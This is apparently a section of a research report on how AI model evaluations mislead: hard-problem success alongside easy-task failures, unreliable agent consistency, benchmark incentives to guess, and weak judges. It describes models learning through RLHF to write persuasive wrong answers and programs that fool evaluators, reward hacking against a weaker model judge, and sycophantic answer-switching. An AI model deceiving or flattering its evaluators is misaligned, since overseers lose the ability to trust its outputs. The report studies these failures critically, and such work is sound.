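*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh et al., 2024) extended the idea to grading. Models answered 905 trivia questions and then graded other models' answers without an answer key. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly but graded only 80% of the answers correctly, and GPT-3.5 fell from 79% to 62%. PaLM-2, an older Google model, was the exception, scoring 66% for answering and 70% for grading. Most of the decline came from grading one weak model, Vicuna, whose answers were often wrong or badly formed. GPT-4 graded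 the other models' answers about as well as it answered the questions. It also failed to accept 7.7% of its own correct answers, which is harder to attribute to bad writing.

Oh and colleagues also call it paradoxical that GPT-4 accepted 35 of 45 correct answers to questions it had got wrong. That seems less strange, because people often recognise a name they could not recall. The result could also mean that GPT-4 approved answers too readily, which matters more when developers use models as judges, as a later section discusses.

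*The Rosetta Paradox* (Jha and Puri, 2024) proposes a third supposed paradox, that models do well in specialist fields and badly on everyday tasks, but the evidence for it is much weaker and doesn't establish a general tendency. The clearest cases are BioBERT and LEGAL-BERT, which scored 94% and 92% in their own fields and 70% and 68% on general tasks. Their developers had trained them on medical and legal text, so these gaps are to be expected. GPT-3, a general model, scored 89% in specialist fields and 86% on general tasks, and the paper's index of the effect for GPT-3 is 0.25 in one table and 0.03 in another.

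### Easy questions that strong models still miss

All of these experiments used models that are now old. The 2026 tests do not repeat the define-then-use design, so they can't show whether that gap has closed. They do show that strong models still fail at things most people find easy. Researchers call this uneven ability "jagged".

The newest of these tests is *Humanity's First Exam*, from Google DeepMind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, written in groups of four close variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants. All five succeeded at least once on every group, so they seem able to solve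 these problems, but not reliably. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception.

Some visual tasks are much harder for models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 items that require looking around an image, for example to count tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5, which does very well on reasoning and programming leaderboards, solved 3.5%.

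Models can also fail on plain-text questions. In a well-known example, a user asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 or 100 metres away. Many models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. Wu, Xue and colleagues (*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, 2026) wrote 1,145 questions with similar traps, such as plans to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and surrounded each trap with numbers to encourage calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested but avoided only 54.8% of the traps. GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, and eight models avoided fewer than 30%.

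The models mostly had the knowledge they needed. Wu and colleagues took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked about the underlying fact on its own. Each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. In two small experiments on the car wash question, the wording around the question greatly affected accuracy. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, got no correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 20 attempts with the bare question, but 85% when the prompt told it to set out the situation and the task before answering. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that the newer Sonnet 4.6 was right every time with such a prompt alone, but at most 30% of the time when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt.

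None of these figures estimates how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues chose questions that made a model fail, and Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. The tests do show that a model can have a piece of knowledge and use it under one prompt but not under another. Whether that counts as a lack of understanding depends partly on how "understanding" is defined, but the definition makes no difference to a user who asks only once and gets the wrong answer.

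*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) offers a partial explanation, based on networks trained on an artificial task whose answer depends on an intermediate quantity. The networks learned mainly the part of that quantity that the task usually needed. Their average error was tiny, but they failed on inputs the researchers constructed to expose the gaps. If language models learn in a similar way, they could do well on ordinary questions and still make large errors on unusual ones, but nobody has shown that this explains the car wash example.

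### Proofs that hold without premise 4

Despite these results, models can do serious intellectual work, as the mathematics of 2026 shows. In August, *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (Gowers, 2026) discussed ten major problems that OpenAI had just announced it had solved. One of the solutions was the first construction of a non-sofic group, and Gowers, a mathematician, understood this to have been among the most important open problems in group theory. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Kelly and colleagues mention this proof alongside the elementary failures. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

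A proof that passes this check is correct whether or not the model understands it. An exam mark is useful mainly as evidence of what else the candidate can do, but mathematicians wanted the proof itself. They don't have to infer anything about the model's grasp of prime numbers, so premise 4 is irrelevant here. The checker also rejects failed attempts before anyone relies on them. Most users have no comparable checker, though a later section covers how far proof checking can help people who can't follow a proof.

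These successes are therefore not enough to defend premise 4. Gowers thought in August that models were not yet better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, though he expected that assessment to be out of date soon. Even a model that surpassed every mathematician might still make simple everyday mistakes, such as telling someone who wants to wash their car to walk to the car wash.

### People who cannot explain what they do

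People can also do things they cannot explain. Most native English speakers put adjectives in the right order but cannot state the rule. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about practical problems, which people often solve using experience they have never put into words. If we credit people with understanding in such cases, it seems unfair to deny that a model understands because it answers questions about its work badly.

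This is a good objection to the generative AI paradox, which treats answering questions as the test of understanding. It is weaker against the potemkin results, where the models could explain the concept but failed to use it. People also fail in this way, as when a learner driver can recite how to park but still hits the kerb.

With learner drivers, we know from long experience of other people which abilities go together and where the gaps usually are, but that experience is a poor guide to models. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that the type of failure matters as well as the rate, because people find it hard to work with a system whose failures they can't anticipate. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), human experts typically know the limits of their competence and current models lack this knowledge, although the studies of overconfidence it cites date from 2024 and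 2025.

This reply seems right, but it concerns users' expectations, which can change as they learn. Someone who uses one model every day will discover some of its weaknesses. That knowledge may not last or carry over to other models, since a longer prompt was enough to bring back the car wash error, and the six models in *An Exam for Active Observers* mostly succeeded on different items.

Users cannot assume that a model that solves a hard problem will also solve easier ones. When an accountant works out a complicated tax question, we stop worrying about whether they can read a date. But a tenant who has watched a model derive the repayment formula for a mortgage cannot assume that it will identify July as the start of the rent increase in their lease. The model's record on many similar leases would be better evidence.

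## Better average scores and less dependable answers

A model's record on many similar leases is still an average, and models that would serve the next tenant very differently can all score 95%. The tenant can read that score as a 95% chance of a correct answer only if the average holds for the next case, which is premise 5 of the argument from score to use. One model might get any given question wrong once in twenty attempts. Another might reply "I don't know" to the hardest 5% and never give a wrong answer. A third might be right about every lease in English and wrong about every lease in Polish.

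### Succeeding every time

Suppose an AI agent pays a tenant's rent each month and gets it right 90% of the time. If the months are independent, the chance of eight correct payments in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. More generally, take n tasks, and let p₁ to pₙ be the agent's chances of succeeding at each of them in a single attempt. The average chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed is

pass^k = (p₁ᵏ + … + pₙᵏ) / n

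The 43% figure holds only if the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^k stays at 90% however many times it repeats the tasks. So an agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%.

Developers sometimes report a different measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, the first agent scores almost 100% and the second scores 90%, so the less dependable agent looks better.

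An agent's average score can rise while its chance of repeated success falls sharply. If an old agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, its average and its pass^k are both 50%. A new agent that solves every task 60% of the time has a higher average, but its chance of solving a given task eight times in a row is under 2%.

### Has reliability risen with accuracy?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent real agents are, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted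 each task five times under the same conditions.

They measured consistency by taking the share of attempts that succeeded on each task, p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1 on that task, and so does one that fails five times out of five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. (An agent whose results were coin flips would average about 0.2, because five flips sometimes agree by luck.)

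Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but consistency remained low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues also found that most agents recovered well when a tool failed or returned an error, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The overall reliability score, which combines consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

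The flat consistency scores mean that the remaining failures are about as hard to predict as before, not that agents fail as often as they did in 2024. The consistency measure deliberately gives no credit for accuracy. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now succeeds three times in five has dropped from 1 to 0.04 on this measure, although its user is better off. On any single task, a higher success rate always makes a run of successes more likely.

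Twenty-six tasks is also a small sample, and Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with only one set of supporting software. They acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective. But they switched off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the ones they tested.

In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working alone where the stakes are high would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering. They doubt that current methods are on course to reach that level. They note that a straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

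Inconsistency also affects which model looks best. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of automating medical assessment with language models, ran twelve models three times each. Several were flawless whenever they completed the task but failed entirely on one or more runs. The study cites other research in which a ranking from one run usually ordered at least one pair of models differently from the majority of three runs. Someone who tests a model once before buying it could easily see only a good run.

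### Why guessing pays

An unreliable model would do less harm if it flagged its uncertain answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of scoring benchmarks discourages this. They asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, even if the question asks for someone's birthday and a blind guess has a 1 in 365 chance. A developer who trains or selects models for high scores will favour the ones that guess.

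Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average result of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a 60% chance it loses 0.6, so it should abstain.

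School exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. The newer part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the prompt and add it to the main benchmarks. Without a stated threshold, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model can suit every penalty. Kalai and colleagues also doubt that separate hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave at most partial credit.

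OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. The last two columns apply the proposed penalties to the published percentages.

| Model | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Points per 100 questions, t = 0.5 | Points per 100 questions, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
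| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than the newer model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error puts the newer model ahead. But the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it attempted, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have beaten both models under either penalty. Neither figure is quite fair, because nobody had told the models about a penalty.

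The comparison illustrates the scoring problem well, but it is weaker evidence that scoring causes hallucinations, because the two models differ in many other ways. Some errors also originate earlier, in the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only that stage should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, since there is no pattern to infer them from. Later training can teach it to abstain instead. OpenAI evidently managed this to some extent with gpt-5-thinking-mini, although its accuracy was two points lower, so the incentive to guess is real but developers can resist it. A revised version of the paper appeared in Nature in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

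A zero on a benchmark question can also mean that the model never finished its answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, capped the length of models' replies to mathematics problems. Three versions of the Qwen model reached the cap before giving a final answer in 49 of 450 attempts. These attempts counted as failures, just as confident mistakes did, but a user can see when an answer is missing.

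### From avoiding questions to answering them wrongly

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) documented a change that fits the incentive Kalai and colleagues later explained. The Nature paper tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. Their tasks included doing additions, solving anagrams, and answering questions about cities and science. Each type of task was worded in 15 ways. Zhou and colleagues marked every reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant replies included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that didn't answer the question.

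Larger models, and models trained further to follow instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, and in GPT-4 avoidance almost disappeared. Many of the questions that earlier models had avoided now got plausible wrong answers, so the share of incorrect replies rose markedly between the early, untrained-to-instruct models and the later ones. Nor did the models generally avoid more questions as the questions got harder. At the other end of the scale, they still made mistakes on tasks that people found easy. There was no level of difficulty at which a user could count on either a right answer or an admission of ignorance. (People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, a problem for a later section.)

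The paper's title is a little unfair to the newer models. Much of the early models' avoidance was rambling text that couldn't be read as an answer, rather than a sign of caution. Some of the later models were more likely to say they didn't know when they avoided a question. Still, users can tell that a rambling reply is useless, but they have no such warning when a wrong answer is plausible.

The study is now dated, and it left out models that use tools or long written reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues said might behave differently. They later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes can't show whether the trend continued.

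### What newer models do when they don't know

In late 2025, *AA-Omniscience* introduced a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which takes the questions a model did not get right and gives the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Zhou and colleagues had used nearly the same ratio. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate would be about 99% for o4-mini and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

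When the benchmark appeared, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to its developer, Artificial Analysis (2025). Models also ranked differently on accuracy and net score. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third with a net score of 20, so it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest net score, 33. Its accuracy was no higher than 57%, so it answered at most about 24% wrongly.

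A model can give more right answers than its predecessor and also more wrong ones. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found this in two successive versions of one model. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67.2%, the highest measured until then, against 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. As a share of all questions, right answers rose by 1.8 points and wrong answers also rose by 1.8 points, from about 22.0% to 23.8%. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the two versions had the same net score. With a penalty of 3 points, the newer version would have done worse, at about −4 per 100 questions against −1.

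A model can answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain. A model that abstains less can give more right answers and more wrong ones, but accuracy scores count only the right ones. Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, and its hallucination rate rose to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

The newest model in this series, Claude Fable 5.2, improved a great deal. It leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so it was wrong on about 12% of the questions. This version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, which makes the improvement more impressive. But when Fable 5.2 didn't have the right answer, it still gave a wrong one more than half the time. Gemini 4 Carbon did so in only 4% of such cases, the lowest rate on the list.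 Leading models now differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer, so there is no longer a general drift from avoidance to error like the one Zhou and colleagues found.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. A buyer needs at least two of the three percentages (right, wrong and abstained) to know how a model behaves. The right balance between answering and abstaining depends on the use. A wrong guess does little harm to somebody brainstorming gift ideas, but it may cost a tenant asking about a notice period their deposit.

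Few other benchmarks reward abstention. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis also runs, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This discourages fabrication, but a model that delivers no document gets no credit for abstaining.

### Knowing which answers are wrong

Models can also express doubt as a number. Rabanser and colleagues had the agents rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task, then checked calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 lease questions right and gives each answer a confidence of 80%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help the tenants tell which 20 answers are wrong.

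Discrimination measures how well a model's confidence ratings separate its right answers from its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The model in the example scores 50%. If it gave 95% confidence to its right answers and 20% to its wrong ones, it would score 100%, and its average stated confidence would still be 80%.

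Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, though nearly all of them were badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. For most models, discarding the lowest-confidence answers on τ-bench would have left a set that was hardly more accurate. Low confidence was a modestly useful warning of error only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

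These results depend on one method, asking models to assess themselves, which Rabanser and colleagues chose because it is available to ordinary users. Software with access to a model's internal activity might get better estimates. A later section considers another option, comparing several answers to the same question. This can catch an unstable guess like the three birthdays, but not an error that the model makes every time.

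### Who gets the wrong answers

Even when a model makes few errors, most of them may affect the same few people. Suppose a housing charity replaces its chatbot. The figures in this table are invented.

| Users | Questions | Old model right | New model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write in the majority language | 900 | 720 (80%) | 810 (90%) |
| Write in a minority language | 100 | 80 (80%) | 50 (50%) |
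| All users | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 860 (86%) |

The overall score rises by 6 points while the second group's error rate goes from 20% to 50%. The smaller a group is, the less its losses affect the overall score. A group that asks 5% of the questions could go from always getting right answers to never getting them, and the overall score would still rise if everyone else's accuracy improved by 6 points. Rabanser and colleagues, in a comparison with research on fairness, point out that only a score of 100% rules out a group that is served worse.

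An overall score can't show how often this happens, and gaps don't always appear. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found no detectable difference in accuracy between the two languages it tested. But the models got nearly all the multiple-choice questions right, which left little room for a gap, so the result is weak evidence about harder questions or less widely used languages. An earlier example in this report did show a difference between programmers working on new projects and those working on old ones.

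The charity could publish a score for each group, but small groups need more test questions than a random sample would give them. If 20 of 1,000 questions come from one group and the model's true accuracy for that group is 80%, chance alone typically moves the group's score by about 9 points. Testers also have to think of each group beforehand. They may compare languages and miss that the model fails people with an unusual type of lease.

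### When the average is enough

Average accuracy is still the right measure for some decisions. A company that sorts 10,000 invoices a month and pays 5 euros to correct each mistake will spend 2,500 euros a month with a model that is 95% accurate and 1,500 with one that is 97% accurate, whichever invoices are missorted. The average is enough here because there are many cases, the costs can simply be added together, no single error is ruinous, and the company bears all the costs itself. A buyer in that position should choose the model with the better average, after accounting for the cost of checking.

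Averages are also more useful when somebody reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a good assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone. It can only be a good assistant if the reviewer can recognise its failures. For a tenant who can't, relying on the average is at best a reasonable bet, and only if the question resembles those in the test.

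The two perspectives can differ even at very high accuracy. An agent that pays the rent for a thousand tenants and succeeds 99.9% of the time will miss about one payment a month, which may satisfy the company that runs it. If the errors are random, each tenant can expect a missed payment about once in 83 years. If the agent instead misreads the same tenant's account every month, that tenant may lose the flat, even though the company's average is the same.

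## Judges who know less than the model they judge

A bank statement shows a missed rent payment, but no such record shows that advice on a lease was bad. The score for the advice therefore depends on a judge's approval, and premise 6 of the argument from score to use treats that approval as a mark of correctness.

Checking a judge leads to a regress, because whoever compares its verdicts with the right ones must also be able to recognise a right answer. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2024) ran into this in *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?*, when they built a system for checking judges. Three models discuss which of two answers is better, and a person steps in only if the models can't agree. The researchers then checked the system itself, a step they called "meta-meta evaluation", against the verdicts of seven university students with relevant expertise. The checking stopped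 there because the researchers chose to trust the students. That is reasonable for everyday questions and short mathematics problems, but it doesn't help when the model knows more than anyone available to judge it.

### Training on what raters like

In a preference rating, a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, as visitors to Chatbot Arena do. Developers also train models on these ratings. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on good examples, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. This lets them train a model on tasks for which nobody can write an answer key.

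The model can also learn to exploit the raters' mistakes. *The Polite Liar* argues that raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that is hedged. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model predicts. Training directly raises only the predicted score. Approval may rise with it while correctness stays the same, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

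Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a small model (Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters) chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the story in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

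| Task and source of the training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on ratings of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

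Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. This is an evaluation paradox because higher approval from equally careful judges plausibly means that a model has improved. The judges were at least as careful as before. They used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. In the second row, they judged more than half of the answers incorrectly.

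After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Its wrong programs were harder to read, so the evaluators relied on their own test cases, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but the evaluator could easily see what was wrong with it.

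### A fault in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, wanted to build on this work but found serious faults in its code. They report in their full account on the ICLR Blogposts site that the training program cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program never gave the reward model the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the resulting model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter.

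The researchers then fixed the set-up by using a newer model that could read whole stories, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They tested only one of the three cases in the table and did not repeat the part with human evaluators. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of that effect.

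*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that many developers cut long texts short during training, and that a reward model without the story is like a rater who has no time to read it. The second point has some merit, since premise 6 has to cover judges who can't check the answer. But few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer, and the original paper presented its training as standard practice. The study therefore shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct, and that people with the evidence in front of them may not notice, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in normal training.

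A cleaner experiment found the same pattern with a model as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics and used a weaker Gemini model to judge which solutions to reward. Both models saw the whole problem. During training, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct solutions fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could detect this decline only because they had an answer key.

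### Flattery and persuasion

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers after RLHF, a large increase. In a simulated marketplace, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and true but misleading statements.

Models can also change their answers to agree with the user. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) had users dispute models' answers in several ways. A casual but confident assertion that another answer was right changed the models' answers 84.5% of the time, more often than any other challenge, but it was among the least likely to correct a wrong answer. The models were still less likely to abandon right answers than wrong ones. A user who approves of a model because it agrees with them is partly approving of their own opinion.

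People can partly resist persuasive errors, depending on what they already know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports conversations in which models argued for true or false claims. When people were unsure, true and false claims persuaded them equally well. False claims did relatively worse with people who were already confident of the truth, but people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders. This may be because the models were more persuasive in general, in which case the advantage of arguing for the truth could shrink further as models improve.

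### How persuasive errors raise a score

Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and a model is right 60% of the time. Of 100 answers, the judge passes 54 of the 60 right ones and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so the model scores 62%. The score is close to the true 60% only because the 8 wrong answers the judge passes nearly offset the 6 right ones it rejects.

If further training then makes the model's errors persuasive enough for half of them to pass, the judge approves 20 wrong answers instead of 8, along with the same 54 right ones. The score rises from 62% to 74%, although the model gives no more correct answers than before. Anyone who relies on the judge is worse off, because 27% of the approved answers are now wrong (20 of 74), up from 13% (8 of 62).

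If the judge's two pass rates are known, it is possible to correct for them, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds them into its estimate of a model's accuracy. In the simplest version,

share of right answers = (score − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

For a score of 62%, the formula gives the correct 60%. For 74% it gives 77%, because the formula still uses a pass rate of 20% for wrong answers, which is now too low. Correctness therefore appears to have risen by 17 points, when the answers have only become more persuasive. To avoid this error, experts have to grade some of each new model's answers so that the pass rates can be measured again.

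### Models as judges

Expert time is expensive, so developers often use a model judge instead. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the practice, describes judges that pick the better of two answers and judges that grade a single answer. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of that paper's comparisons, while people agreed with one another on 81%. This is good evidence that a model can predict people's preferences. But a model can do this by sharing people's weaknesses, so the agreement rate is weak evidence that it recognises right answers that people miss.

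Model judges also have biases of their own:

- Length: GPT-4 and an early Claude model preferred answers of about 100 words with factual errors to correct ones of about 50 words. People also favour longer answers, but much less strongly.
- Order: many models favour whichever answer comes first, whereas people tend to favour the one they saw last.
- Own style: GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher.

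Running each comparison in both orders easily cancels the bias from order. Length bias is harder to correct for, because a longer answer is sometimes better. These figures come from 2023 models, but the problem persists. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, tried one leading model as a judge and reproduced the behaviour known from earlier research at the first attempt. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) note that models trained specifically to judge can outperform leading general models despite being smaller, and that they resist the common biases better.

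Model judges probably agree with people less often in specialist fields. *The LLM-Judge Ceiling* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, reports 64% to 68% agreement in areas such as dietetics, mental health and law, but these figures are rough and come from other people's studies. Earlier sections gave two related examples, the model judges that disagreed with a physician about triage and the models that were better at answering trivia questions than at grading the answers.

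### How much expert work a judge can save

A judge can agree with experts at a high rate and still be useless. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that approves every answer will agree with the experts on 90% of them without ever catching a mistake.

A judge can even put models in the wrong order. Suppose a model judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key for scoring two other models. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more. It gives the same wrong answers as the judge on the other 15, so it scores 95%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, and matches the judge's wrong answers on only 5, so it scores 85%. The key puts Model A ten points ahead, although Model B is actually ten points better. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this reversal always happens with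 yes-or-no questions if every model is right wherever the judge is right. When they used Llama 3 70B, with an accuracy of 79%, to grade the ten best models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

One remedy is to combine many cheap verdicts from a model judge with a few from experts. The judge grades all the answers, the experts grade a random sample, and the difference on that sample corrects the judge's average:

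estimate = judge's average on all answers + (experts' average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

The estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is. Dorner and colleagues asked how much expert work this can save. They found that no unbiased method using these data can make an expert sample worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times its size, where ρ is the correlation between the experts' verdicts and the judge's. If the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model is right, ρ² is at most one half, and the factor is at most 2. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 expert verdicts still needs at least 500, even with a million verdicts from the judge.

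The judge in the worked example above agrees with the truth on 86% of answers, compared with the model's accuracy of 60%, so this limit does not apply to it. Even so, ρ² is only about 0.5, which means that 100 expert verdicts combined with the judge's give as precise an estimate as about 200 expert verdicts alone. Once the judge passes half of the model's errors, which is when the developer most needs it to detect a problem, ρ² falls to 0.2 and the same 100 verdicts are equivalent to only 125.

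Dorner and colleagues tested models that are now old, but their proof doesn't depend on the models. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversations, yes-or-no verdicts exceeded the factor of 2 only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit also applies to human raters who are less accurate than the model, but not when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could raise the limit to 4. Most proposed solutions therefore try to make judging easier.

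### Tests of function and comparisons

Huyen first recommends checking whether the answer works. A judge who couldn't write a program to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers can still give it 15 and 20 and see whether it returns 5. This helps a weaker judge a great deal when the task has a measurable result. But someone has to choose the tests, and in Wen and colleagues' study, wrong programs passed tests that experienced students wrote. Much of the advice people ask for is also harder to check, just as a single chess move is harder to judge than the result of a game.

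Comparing two answers is easier for a judge than grading one, and it cancels out general leniency, which benefits both answers equally. But a preference for long or confident answers can still bias the result when one answer is longer or more confident. RLHF usually starts from comparisons and is still vulnerable to persuasive errors. A comparison also can't show that both answers are wrong.

### Debate before a non-expert

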